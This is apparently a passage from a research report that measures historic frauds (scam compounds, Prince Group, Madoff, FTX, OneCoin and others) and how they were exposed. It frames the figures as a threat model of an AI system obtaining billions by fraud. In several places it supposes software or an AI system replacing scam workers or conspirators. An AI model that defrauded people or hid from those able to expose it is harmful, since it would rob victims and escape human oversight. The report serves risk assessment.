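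### The workforce

Different people handle different parts of the scam. In one scheme that the US Department of Justice describes, "introducers" befriended the victims and passed them to "account managers", who gave payment instructions and ran the false portfolios. A separate network in New York supplied bank accounts in the names of shell companies, and others moved the money back to Cambodia. A ledger from one compound listed the buildings and floors used for each scheme, with separate chat operations for victims in Europe and America, Vietnam, China and Taiwan.

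Many workers answered advertisements for jobs in technology or customer service. The US Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* reports that compound operators then take the workers' passports and use debts, beatings and threats to make them work. The operators especially look for English speakers, and some former workers had daily quotas of Americans to approach. Fortune (2024) cites a United Nations estimate that compounds hold more than 200,000 people. The US Department of Justice cites a later estimate of more than 350,000 workers in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which includes willing criminals.

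### How much money the compounds take

Estimates of the annual total differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Amount per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates cited by the US Department of Justice | $50–75 billion | Revenue of scam groups in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar |
| Griffin and Mei | $27.8 billion (2021–2023) | Cryptocurrency sent to suspicious accounts at exchanges |
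| US Treasury | at least $10 billion (2024) | Americans' losses to scams based in Southeast Asia |
| FBI | $5.8 billion (2024) | Reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, wherever the scammers were |
| Griffin and Mei | $5.6 billion (2021–2023) | The part of the $27.8 billion that came from Western exchanges |

Griffin and Mei traced money from cryptocurrency addresses that more than 4,000 victims had paid. This method picks up payments from victims who never reported the scam, but it can also pick up money that did not come from scams. Griffin told American Banker that some of the total could be the proceeds of other crimes. *More on Pig Butchering* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) notes that the study measures flows and includes some double-counting, such as when a network moves the same money from one exchange to another.

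The first widely reported total from Griffin and Mei's study was $75.3 billion between January 2020 and February 2024. Some newspapers called this the amount stolen, which the study had not claimed. Protos' *Blockchain forensics expert has doubts over $75B ‘pig butchering’ report* shows that specialists also questioned the total. Earlier estimates had been in the low billions, but DSHR's Blog defends a higher figure, arguing that Griffin and Mei traced much more of the scammers' network. The study's drafts are also hard to reconcile, since a later figure of $27.8 billion a year comes to $83 billion in three years, more than the earlier total for four.

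Investigators who count only money they can link to a particular crime get far lower figures. The US Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* states that Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, laundered at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. The department tied only $36 million of that to cryptocurrency investment scams and $300 million to other online scams.

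The $50–75 billion estimate is the hardest to assess. It equals nearly half the combined economic output of the main host countries, and the court filing does not explain how it was calculated. The American figure of $10 billion also has no stated method, but it is plausible given the FBI's $5.8 billion in reported losses.

### Takings per worker

Dividing the regional revenue by the regional workforce gives a rough idea of what one worker brings in:

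$50 billion ÷ 350,000 = about $143,000 a year

$75 billion ÷ 350,000 = about $214,000 a year

These figures are gross takings, before the operators pay for buildings, guards, bribes and money laundering, and they could easily be too high. If the true inflow is nearer Griffin and Mei's $27.8 billion, each worker brings in about $79,000, and even that may include double-counted money. Americans' losses alone come to about $29,000 per worker, which is too low for a total because it excludes victims in other countries. The number of workers is equally uncertain, and it may include guards and managers who never write to a victim. A figure between $30,000 and $200,000 per worker seems reasonable, but the evidence doesn't support a narrower range.

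According to the US Treasury, the New York network handled $18 million from 259 Americans, or about $69,500 each. At that average, the $143,000 to $214,000 that a worker brings in each year would come from only two or three victims. The true number may be higher, because victims in poorer countries probably lose less, but a worker with a daily quota of strangers to approach must still spend most of the year on conversations that bring in no money.

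Software could take over these failed conversations cheaply, and the compounds have already automated some of the work of contacting people. The US Department of Justice describes two facilities where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts, about 61 per phone. People still had to gain the victims' trust. The experiments described in "What AI systems have been measured to do" test whether language models can do that too.

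Software that matched 1,000 average workers would bring in between $30 million and $200 million a year at the rates above. The upper figure is more than Rimasauskas obtained in total. But revenue would not keep rising in proportion to the number of conversations, because scammers already compete for the same victims, and somebody would still have to provide accounts to receive the money. The operators would save little on wages, since they pay many of their workers little or nothing. They would save more on dormitories, guards and bribes to keep the police away.

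### The Prince Group

On 14 October 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Chen Zhi, the founder of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with interests in property, banking and tourism. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* lists the charges as conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors say the group built and ran at least ten compounds. They also asked a court in Brooklyn to let the government keep 127,271 bitcoin it already held, then worth about $15 billion. The same day the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Chen and his companies.

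No court has tested these allegations at trial, and Prince Group has rejected them, according to *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia’s Prince Group* (Young, Davies and Yan, 2026).

There is little evidence of how much the group took. One of Chen's alleged accomplices boasted in 2022 that the group had earned over $30 million a day in 2018 from scams and "related illicit activities", which would be about $11 billion a year. This is hard to believe. The highest estimate the US Department of Justice cites for Cambodia's whole scam industry is $19 billion a year, and if each worker took in the regional average, $11 billion would require between 51,000 and 77,000 workers. The accomplice may have exaggerated or included the group's large gambling business. The only total that the filing ties to a specific number of victims is the $18 million taken through the New York network over about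 15 months.

Cambodia announced in January 2026 that it had arrested Chen and sent him to China, where he faces a separate investigation. Davis+Gilbert's *Byteing Back* (2026) notes that the US charges still stand and that the case over the bitcoin does not depend on where he is tried. Since then the US Treasury has sanctioned nine more people and 26 more companies, including a man it describes as the group's second-in-command.

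The bitcoin case has become a dispute about how the US government got the coins. VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ* reports that on 29 December 2020 hackers emptied the wallets of Lubian, a bitcoin-mining business linked to Prince Group, within two hours. They took almost exactly the number of coins the United States now holds. Chen and his company sent about 1,500 messages over public blockchains offering the hackers a reward, but got no answer. American officials have not explained how or when they obtained the coins, and a Chinese government agency has accused the United States of the theft.

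In March 2026 Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that prosecutors could not connect the bitcoin to any crime. Prosecutors replied that he had no right to take part in the case. Dozens of others have also claimed the coins. According to the latest reports, the case is unresolved.

### Why the bitcoin is not a measure of the victims' losses

The $15 billion value of the bitcoin mainly reflects the price of bitcoin, though reports often use it as a measure of the fraud. The same coins were worth about $3.5 billion when they disappeared in 2020. By the time VnExpress described the court case in 2026, their value had fallen from $15 billion to about $9 billion, and no victim had got any money back.

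Many of the coins also never belonged to a victim. Bitcoin mining earns new coins for running computers that verify transactions. The FBI traced about 61,230 of the coins, nearly half of the total, through three sets of transfers:

- About 11,116 came directly from mining.
- Another 26,115 came from a wallet that had received large amounts of newly mined bitcoin.
- The remaining 23,999 came from accounts at a Chinese exchange.

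Prosecutors argue that the mined coins are still proceeds of fraud because stolen money paid for the mining. Chen allegedly boasted that the profit was considerable "because there is no cost". Even if the prosecutors are right, the value of the coins depends on how well the mining business did, so it is a poor measure of how much the victims paid. The total also leaves out the money that Chen and his associates had already spent, allegedly on purchases including yachts, private jets and a Picasso.

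Zhimin Qian ran Ponzi schemes in China from 2014 to 2017, and British police later seized 61,000 bitcoin from her. Мінфін's *61 000 BTC на £3,8 млрд* (2026) values the coins at about £3.8 billion, more than six times the roughly £600 million her victims lost. It also reports that the price has risen about 200-fold since the purchase, which would mean the coins cost about £19 million. In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled that Chinese law determines the victims' property rights, which may make it harder for them to claim a share of the increase.

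The bitcoin is more useful as evidence of free cash. If the allegations are true, by the end of 2020 Chen controlled about $3.5 billion that no bank could freeze and that he did not need to pay victims. Madoff's account held more at its peak, but he needed nearly all of it for withdrawals. However, anyone who obtained the keys to Chen's wallets could take all of his bitcoin at once.

### Many victims and no common pool

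Qian's schemes took in about 40.2 billion yuan and paid back 34.1 billion, or 85 percent, because she, like Madoff, had to keep earlier investors satisfied. A scam compound doesn't have to do this. Each victim sees only their own false account, so when the scammers refuse a large withdrawal, they lose only that victim, whom they were going to abandon anyway. There can't be a run on the compound, because the victims don't know each other and have no reason to withdraw at the same time.

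Exposure also does less damage to scam compounds than to Madoff's fraud, where a warning threatened the whole scheme. If one false trading site is exposed, the scammers can open another under a new name. Prince Group ran its gambling business on duplicate websites for the same reason. Payment companies can reappear too. After cutting Huione off from American banks, the US Treasury had to propose extending the ban to a related company, H-Pay, and any successor.

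### Protection from officials

Compounds with dormitories, high walls and hundreds of workers are hard to hide, so their owners need the authorities to leave them alone. The US Department of Justice alleges that Prince Group executives bribed officials in several countries to warn them of raids. One of Chen's ledgers recorded hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements for bribes and luxury purchases, including a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior official of a foreign government. Another official, who had received expensive watches, helped Chen get a diplomatic passport. The US Treasury has separately sanctioned a Cambodian senator, Kok An, over scam operations.

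In parts of Myanmar, the groups that protected scam compounds had their own armed forces. Global Times' *Chinese courts sentence three Myanmar-based Wei family crime group members to death* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that the Wei family set up compounds in the Kokang region from 2019 and guarded the scam bosses there. The courts found that the family's two groups had handled more than 12.2 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) in gambling and fraud money and had helped kill people who refused to obey.

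This protection lasted only as long as governments tolerated it. China and Myanmar began joint operations in 2023 and broke up four major criminal groups in Kokang. By the end of 2025, Chinese courts had tried more than 27,000 cases linked to fraud in northern Myanmar. Chen had apparently been safe in Cambodia for about ten years before its government stripped him of his citizenship and handed him over.

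## How much, how fast and with how many people

The five frauds described so far range from one man sending false emails to an industry with hundreds of thousands of workers. Five is a small sample, so this comparison adds three other frauds that took billions of dollars.

### Stanford, 1MDB and OneCoin

Allen Stanford owned a bank in Antigua that sold certificates of deposit, which are fixed-rate savings products. According to the Justice Department's *Allen Stanford Sentenced to 110 Years in Prison*, the bank usually paid more interest than American banks did and claimed to hold cautious investments that it could sell quickly, but it managed only 10 to 15 percent of its assets that way. Stanford secretly lent billions of dollars to his own companies, including restaurants and a cricket tournament, which lost hundreds of millions a year. He used money from new depositors to repay those who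 withdrew. Prosecutors say he misappropriated $7 billion over 20 years, and the judge ordered him to pay back $5.9 billion.

In 2008 new deposits fell and withdrawals rose. Stanford's accountants then raised the stated value of a property from $63.5 million, the price the bank had paid that year, to $3.1 billion, which brought in no cash.

1MDB was a Malaysian government investment fund. US prosecutors allege in civil complaints that senior officials, their associates and Low Taek Jho (known as Jho Low) took more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015. The Justice Department's *Over $1 Billion in Misappropriated 1MDB Funds Now Repatriated to Malaysia* lists what they allegedly bought, including a 300-foot yacht, paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and shares in the music company EMI. The United States had returned about $1.4 billion to Malaysia by June 2024, according to the IRS's *Justice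 Department repatriates $1.4B misappropriated 1MDB funds to Malaysia* (2024).

Ruja Ignatova and Karl Sebastian Greenwood founded OneCoin in Bulgaria in 2014 to sell a worthless cryptocurrency. Members earned commissions for recruiting new buyers. The IRS's *Co-founder of multibillion-dollar cryptocurrency scheme “OneCoin” sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2023) reports that the scheme took in more than $4 billion from at least 3.5 million people between the last quarter of 2014 and the last quarter of 2016, or roughly $1,100 each. OneCoin set the coin's price itself, raising it from €0.50 to €29.95 and never lowering it.

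OneCoin kept selling after 2016, so its total takings were higher. Greenwood earned a 5 percent commission on worldwide sales and made about $300 million in all. If the commission was his only income from the scheme, total sales were about $6 billion. OCCRP's *US Indicts Co-Founder of OneCoin Ponzi Scheme* (2020) gives a much higher figure of up to $16 billion.

### The eight cases side by side

In this table, "knowing insiders" are people whom courts have convicted or prosecutors have accused, so the true numbers may be higher or lower.

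| Case | Claimed value | Net loss | Free cash | Duration | Knowing insiders | Did victims meet the organisers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | $65bn | $17.3–20bn | A small part of the $5.6bn peak balance | 17 to 35 years | Up to 15 | A few did; most invested through funds |
| Wirecard | €24bn | About €3bn (alleged) | Unknown | About 5 years | About 5 (alleged) | Most shareholders did not |
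| FTX | $32bn | $11bn | Over $4bn, spent over time | 3.5 years | 4 | Customers generally did not |
| Google and Facebook | None | $120m | Unknown | 2 to 3 years | 1 named | No |
| Scam compounds | Unknown | $28–75bn a year (disputed) | $3.5bn at one group (alleged) | About 10 years at one group | Up to 350,000 workers | No |
| Stanford | Over $8bn | $5.9–7bn | Billions, lent to his companies over time | 20 years | Up to 7 | They dealt with his bank |
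| 1MDB | Unknown | $4.5bn (alleged) | Possibly most of the $4.5bn, over time | About 7 years | Unknown | Officials of the fund took part |
| OneCoin | Possibly over €39bn | About $4bn | Up to €2.7bn, over time | 2.25 years of records | At least 5 | Other members recruited most of them |

The net losses for Stanford, 1MDB and OneCoin are approximate. The Stanford and 1MDB figures are the sums the organisers took, because the Justice Department does not compare what victims paid in with what they got back. OneCoin's members lost less than $4 billion overall if OneCoin paid their commissions from that sum.

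Claimed value was about 3.8 times net loss for Madoff, 8 times for Wirecard and 2.9 times for FTX. These ratios are not strictly comparable, because Madoff's $65 billion appeared on clients' statements, whereas the Wirecard and FTX figures are investors' valuations of the companies. Stanford's ratio was only 1.1 to 1.4, probably because his bank promised modest interest, so balances could not grow far beyond deposits.

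OneCoin may have had the highest ratio of claimed value to money taken in. In August 2015 Ignatova wrote to Greenwood about 1.3 billion "fake coins", which OneCoin had given to members but which did not exist even in its own records. At the January 2019 price, those coins alone would have had a claimed value of about €39 billion. OneCoin's recorded sales to the end of 2016 were €4.037 billion, according to the IRS's *Head of legal and compliance for multibillion-dollar cryptocurrency pyramid scheme OneCoin* (2024).

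How much of the money a fraudster could spend depended largely on how much he had to pay back. The Christian Science Monitor's *JPMorgan to pay up for role in Madoff scheme* reports that Madoff held about $300 million in total when the FBI arrested him, less than half a percent of the balances on his clients' statements. Bankman-Fried spent more than a third of the $11 billion on things that did little to keep FTX going. The people who allegedly robbed 1MDB may have been even freer to spend, because part of the money came from bonds issued in the fund's name, which left the fund with the debt.

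OneCoin recorded "profits" of €2.735 billion, or 68 percent of its sales. If these figures are right, it kept far more of the money it took in than a Ponzi scheme usually can. The organisers still had to move the money through the banking system. Bloomberg Law's *‘Cryptoqueen’ Sidekick Gets 20 Years For $4 Billion Ponzi* reports that one helper laundered $400 million and another $300 million. According to Stabroek News, investigators had by March 2019 located $1.2 billion of investors' money, much of which had passed through at least 21 countries.

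### Money per year and per person

Madoff's $17.3 billion over 17 years is about $1.0 billion a year, or $1.1 billion if the fraud lasted 16 years. The $17.3 billion divided among 15 people is about $1.2 billion each. The table gives the same calculations for the other cases, and its last column divides each sum by both years and people.

| Case | Sum | Years | Per year | People | Per person | Per person per year |
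|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | $17.3bn | 17 | $1.0bn | 15 | $1.2bn | $68m |
| Wirecard | €3bn | 5 | €0.6bn | 5 | €0.6bn | €120m |
| FTX | $11bn | 3.5 | $3.1bn | 4 | $2.8bn | $790m |
| Google and Facebook | $120m | 2.5 | $48m | 1 | $120m | $48m |
| Scam compounds | $27.8bn | 1 | $27.8bn | 350,000 | $79,000 | $79,000 |
| Stanford | $7bn | 20 | $0.35bn | 7 | $1.0bn | $50m |
| 1MDB | $4.5bn | 7 | $0.64bn | Unknown | – | – |
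| OneCoin | $4bn | 2.25 | $1.8bn | 5 | $0.8bn | $360m |

By this measure, each of the four FTX insiders obtained about 10,000 times as much per year as a worker in a scam compound. But these frauds relied on the labour of many more people than the insiders. FTX's other employees ran a working exchange, which was why customers deposited money, and OneCoin's members did much of its selling. An AI system that replaced only the conspirators would still need someone or something to do that work.

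The yearly figures are averages, and a fraud may bring in very little at first. For example, Stabroek News reports OneCoin sales of €3.35 billion for the two years to September 2016, and the IRS figure of €4.037 billion includes one more quarter. If both figures come from the same accounts, OneCoin sold about €690 million of coins in that last quarter, compared with an average of about €420 million in the previous eight.

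### How the disputed figures change the rates

The rate for Madoff is particularly uncertain because the sum and the starting date are in dispute. WLRN's *JPMorgan Chase to Pay $1.7 Billion to Madoff Victims* (2014) puts the amount he stole at about $13 billion. Spread over about 35 years, starting in the early 1970s, that is less than $0.4 billion a year, whereas Picard's $20 billion over 16 years is $1.25 billion a year. The number of people matters just as much. If only five of the fifteen understood the whole scheme, the $17.3 billion comes to about $3.5 billion each.

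Wirecard's rate is also very uncertain. The judges' minimum of €747 million gives about €0.15 billion a year, a quarter of the figure based on the prosecutors' estimate. Braun's version, in which others stole up to €1.9 billion, gives up to €0.38 billion a year.

FTX's rate falls to $2.3 billion a year if we count only the $8 billion that customers lost. The 3.5-year period starts at the exchange's founding. If most of the money disappeared in the last two years, the rate in those years was closer to $5 billion a year. Stanford's rate falls to about $0.26 billion a year if we use the $5.9 billion judgment and count from 1985, when he opened his first bank. His number of insiders is uncertain because three of the people counted were still awaiting trial when the judge sentenced him in 2012. Without them, the $7 billion comes to $1.75 billion per insider.

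FTX remains the fastest of the single enterprises under most of these assumptions. The main exception is OneCoin at its highest estimate, $16 billion between late 2014 and March 2019, which would be about $3.6 billion a year. The scam compounds take money far faster than any of these, but they are a whole industry. The other seven cases total about $47 billion, which the compounds would take in less than two years even at Griffin and Mei's estimate.

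### The advantage of running an institution

Most of the people who obtained billions with few accomplices already controlled an institution that others trusted. Madoff ran a registered securities firm, Braun a DAX company, Bankman-Fried a large exchange and Stanford a bank, while the officials at 1MDB were in charge of public money. Those who ran financial firms did not have to persuade each victim from the beginning, because people routinely hand money to banks, brokers and exchanges.

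OneCoin and the scam compounds show that a trusted institution is not essential. Their organisers instead needed very large numbers of people to recruit buyers or write to strangers. OneCoin also relied on Bitcoin's fame, much as Rimasauskas relied on Quanta's reputation. At Greenwood's sentencing, the judge said that Madoff would never have targeted OneCoin's victims because "they were too small", Bloomberg Law reports.

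Eight hand-picked cases can't establish how much an institution helps, but data on smaller frauds also suggest that it does. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, asks its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people misused the resources of the organisation they worked for. The median loss was $475,000 when the culprit was an owner or executive and $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee. Frauds by owners and executives also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months compared with 8.

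The median loss was also larger when people had accomplices, at $324,000 for groups of three or more compared with $55,000 for people acting alone. At that median, a group of three would have taken $108,000 per person, about twice as much as someone acting alone. We can't tell from this how much the accomplices contributed, since people who see a chance to steal a large sum may be more likely to need help.

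### Ordinary frauds

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) covers 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. A few were pyramid schemes, which require investors to recruit others. The table compares all 376 with the frauds in ACFE's survey.

| Measure | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzi schemes: money invested | $5.1m | $14.7m | $39.0m | $208m |
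| Ponzi schemes: money the organiser took | $1.0m | $2.3m | $7.0m | $13.4m |
| Ponzi schemes: duration | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 5.0 years | 4.3 years |
| Workplace frauds: loss | $22,000 | $104,000 | $600,000 | $1.46m |

The median workplace fraud lasted 12 months. These frauds are much smaller than Ponzi schemes partly because most culprits take money from a single employer, while the median Ponzi scheme had 150 investors. The SEC may also prefer to prosecute larger cases. Even so, the net loss from Madoff's scheme was more than 1,000 times the total invested in the median Ponzi scheme.

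Fifty-seven percent of the Ponzi schemes had a single organiser, so most did not need a conspiracy. Deason and colleagues also looked for features linked to larger or longer schemes. Only payments to recruiters, such as commissions and referral rewards, were clearly associated with the amount raised. Schemes that paid recruiters took in about 60 percent more money, other things being equal, although the statistical model explained less than 2 percent of the variation in size. The history of OneCoin fits this pattern.

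Schemes lasted longer when organisers targeted the elderly or people with whom they shared a religion, ethnic background or other social tie. Schemes that advertised in the mass media were about 40 percent shorter. Deason and colleagues suggest that advertising makes it harder to build trust and easier for the authorities to notice the scheme. An AI that wrote to millions of strangers might face the same problems.

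The famous cases are at the top of a very unequal distribution. The 376 schemes took in about $78 billion in total. The smaller three quarters can't have taken more than 94 × ($5.1 million + $14.7 million + $39.0 million), or about $5.5 billion, so the largest 94 schemes took at least 93 percent of the money. Neither the famous cases nor the 376 schemes include undetected frauds or attempts that failed at the start. Including the failures would lower the typical amount, perhaps by a lot.

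### Typical, strong and extreme results

A typical workplace fraudster who gets caught has taken about $100,000 over a year. A typical Ponzi schemer whom the SEC prosecutes has raised about $15 million over three years and taken about $2.3 million of it. An AI system that did as well as the Ponzi schemer would have about $740,000 a year to spend, or less if it had to pay the scheme's running costs out of that money.

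A strong result is between $40 million and a few hundred million dollars over two to five years. Roughly a quarter of prosecuted Ponzi schemes reached the lower end of this range. Rimasauskas's $120 million is in this range, as is WinCapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that took about €100 million from more than 10,000 people between 2003 and 2008. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme* (2016), WinCapita's victims were about 0.2 percent of Finland's population.

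Extreme frauds have obtained $3 billion to $20 billion, at an average rate of a few hundred million to about $3 billion a year. The amount a fraudster could spend freely is much harder to estimate, but Bankman-Fried's roughly $4 billion of discretionary spending is among the highest well-supported figures. A threat model in which an AI system raises billions of dollars by fraud therefore requires the system to match what a handful of people have done in the past few decades. Most of them started with a bank, a brokerage, an exchange or a state fund.

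## What exposed the frauds

The fraud at FTX lasted at most three and a half years, while Madoff's lasted at least 17. Madoff's fraud continued despite suspicions about him, and the SEC received its first complaint about money placed with him 16 years before the FBI arrested him. How long a fraud lasts depends both on when somebody notices it and on when somebody with the power to stop it acts.

### Four causes of exposure

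A fraud can come to light when the cash runs out, or when someone checks with a third party, such as the bank that supposedly holds the money. An insider may talk, or an internal document may leak. An outsider may use public information to show that the claimed results are impossible.

Madoff's scheme ended when the cash ran out, although outsiders had shown years earlier that his trades were impossible. Stanford's bank failed in much the same way, as deposits fell and withdrawals rose in 2008. At FTX, a leaked balance sheet led to a run that used up the cash. Leaked documents also damaged Wirecard, but it collapsed only after two Philippine banks denied having its money. The Arup fraud was exposed when the employee asked the head office directly. Rimasauskas's fraud may have been exposed in a similar way, if Quanta asked about its missing payments.

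The scam compounds, by contrast, lose little when one victim discovers the fraud. Those in Kokang closed because governments broke up the groups that ran them.

None of these frauds ended because an outsider showed that the numbers were impossible. A fraudster can usually answer such an argument with another story. Madoff could claim to have private trading partners, and Wirecard said its suspicious customer names were only labels. A bank's statement that an account does not exist is much harder to explain away.

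### From the first warning to the end

The delay between warning and collapse is reasonably clear in four cases.

| Case | First credible warning | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | 1992: complaint about a company that placed its money with him | December 2008 | About 16 years |
| Stanford | 1997: SEC examiners suspect a Ponzi scheme | February 2009 | 11 to 12 years |
| Wirecard | April 2015: first *Financial Times* articles | June 2020 | 5 years and 2 months |
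| FTX | 2 November 2022: leaked balance sheet | 11 November 2022 | 9 days |

Other starting points are defensible. Madoff's delay is about eight years if we count from Markopolos's first complaint in 2000. Wirecard's is 12 years if we count from the shareholders' association's criticism in 2008, but prosecutors date the alleged conspiracy only to 2015 or shortly before. Wirecard's delay is 17 months if we count from the documents published in January 2019. FTX's would be about three years if we count from the 2019 lawsuit, though that suit was not about customers' deposits.

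FTX collapsed quickly after the leak because the warning reached people who could withdraw their money immediately. The complaints about Madoff went to a regulator, and most of his clients never saw them. Wirecard's lenders could read the warnings in a newspaper, but they had agreed to wait for repayment.

Stanford's fraud grew while the SEC delayed. SEC examiners in Fort Worth looked at his business in 1997, 1998, 2002 and 2004, and each time concluded that it was probably a Ponzi scheme or something similar. The potential fraud grew from $250 million to $1.5 billion over those years, according to the agency's inspector general, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Report Finds Catastrophic Failure By SEC In Stanford Ponzi Case*. By the end, Stanford had taken about $7 billion. The SEC formally alleged a Ponzi scheme on 27 February 2009, after reviewing documents from the court-appointed receiver,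 according to the SEC Office of Inspector General.

### Who detects corporate fraud

A handful of famous cases can't show which causes of exposure are most common. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied a much larger sample in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010). They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept only those against American companies with assets of at least $750 million. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, along with a few other groups. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Most remain allegations because the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

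Dyck and his colleagues read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the fraud. The companies' shares fell by an average of 20 percent in the two days around the date the researchers identified as the first exposure, so that date was probably right in most cases.

In about 30 percent of the cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

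| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

A few other sources exposed the rest. The figure for short sellers is partly a guess. They rarely identify themselves, so Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against a company had risen unusually far in the three months before the fraud became public. Journalists mattered more in the biggest frauds. Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements raises the journalists' share to 24 percent and lowers the auditors' to 7 percent.

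Commercial banks, investment banks and stock exchanges exposed none of the 152 frauds. This fits JPMorgan's behaviour towards Madoff, since it mainly protected itself.

The smaller frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey also came to light most often because somebody spoke up. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, internal audits 15 percent, reviews by managers 13 percent and external audits 3 percent at most. Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, and so exposed about 24 percent of all the frauds. Customers and suppliers gave nearly a third of the tips, which makes it more plausible that a supplier's question exposed Rimasauskas.

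### How much fraud stays hidden

Both of these studies cover only frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) tries to estimate the share that nobody discovers. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, which all had to find new auditors. Journalists and short sellers also looked at these companies more closely, hoping to find another fraud like Enron's.

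The researchers compared how often frauds begun before the end of November 2001 came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. Suppose fraud emerged at 3 percent of the former clients and 1 percent of the others. If both groups were equally likely to cheat, the others must have hidden at least two frauds for every one that came to light. The true number could be higher, because some frauds at Andersen's former clients may have gone undetected despite the closer scrutiny.

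The estimated share of frauds that come to light ranged from 29 to 52 percent, depending on the definition of fraud. The best estimate was 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 24 to 45 percent), which implies that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. That figure includes allegations that no court has tested.

The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research found that Andersen was about as rigorous as its competitors. If its clients did cheat more, other companies' frauds come to light more often than estimated.

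The 33 percent figure should not be applied to Ponzi schemes. A company that has exaggerated its profits can sometimes stop and make up the difference from later earnings without anybody noticing. A Ponzi scheme owes money it doesn't have, so it normally ends in a visible collapse.

### Whether accomplices are the weak point

The median fraud in ACFE's data lasted 12 months whether it involved one person, two people, or three or more. The data do not show that extra accomplices make a fraud easier to expose, even though any of them might talk. Groups of three or more took money much faster, at a median of $27,000 a month compared with $4,600 for people acting alone.

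Accomplices may help hide a fraud, for instance when one approves a false payment that another requested, and this could offset the risk that one of them talks. The survey can't show whether it does, because it leaves out the groups and individuals who weren't caught.

In the large cases, accomplices mostly talked only after the fraud had collapsed. None of the other fourteen people convicted over Madoff's fraud exposed it. Wang, Ellison and Singh testified against Bankman-Fried once FTX was bankrupt, and Bellenhaus confessed after Wirecard had failed. The Wirecard documents that reached the *Financial Times* came from an inquiry by Pav Gill, who was not an accomplice. An honest colleague who can see the records may be a bigger danger to a fraudster than an accomplice, who would have to confess to a crime to expose the fraud.

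### Grimes's model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. In his model, every conspirator has the same small chance p of leaking the secret each year, and a single leak exposes it. With n conspirators over t years, the chance of exposure is approximately

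L = 1 − e^(−npt)

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals: the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study that denied penicillin to black men with syphilis, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each scandal came out. For the NSA, he counted all 30,000 staff over six years, which gives a p of 4.09 in a million.

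For 15 insiders over 16 years, roughly Madoff's case,

npt = 15 × 0.00000409 × 16 = 0.00098

so the chance of exposure is about 0.1 percent. Taken literally, Madoff's group was almost certain to keep its secret. But Grimes had deliberately chosen a low value of p, to be generous to the conspiracy theories he was testing. The FBI case gives a value 60 times higher, which raises the chance to 5.7 percent.

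The model has attracted a lot of criticism. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that it rests on only three examples, that none of them involves a small group, and that the numbers of conspirators are guesses. Only a small part of the NSA's staff can have known about the surveillance. If 300 people knew instead of 30,000, p would be 100 times higher, and Madoff's group would have had about a 9 percent chance of being exposed.

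Robbins also found a mathematical error in how the model handles groups that shrink over time. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction*. The results for a group of constant size, including those above, did not change.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that Grimes had used only conspiracies that came to light. Nobody knows how many never did, and leaving them out makes the estimate of p too high. Counting whole workforces lowers the estimate, so we can't tell whether it ends up too high or too low. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who noted that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators, whereas the model is about leaks by conspirators.

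Wirecard and FTX are further reasons not to rely on the model. With five insiders over five years, Wirecard had a 0.01 percent chance of a leak according to the model. The chance for FTX, with four insiders over three and a half years, is even lower. Both chances are still below 1 percent at the FBI rate, yet revealing documents leaked from both companies. We can't estimate the true rate from two cases that we know about because they were exposed, but they do suggest that counting only the conspirators is a mistake. If 200 Wirecard employees could see suspicious records for five years, the modeled chance of a leak is 0.4 percent at the lower rate and more than 20 percent at the FBI rate.

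The model also assumes that one leak ends the conspiracy, but Wirecard went on borrowing after the *Financial Times* published its internal documents, and FTX paid to settle complaints. Hagen argues that conspiracies in general can survive a leak because people often ignore or disbelieve it.

### Why people with authority did not act

Evidence was often available for years before anyone used it. The SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that the SEC had "more than ample information" about Madoff. The agency needed someone willing to follow up on that information more than it needed better detection.

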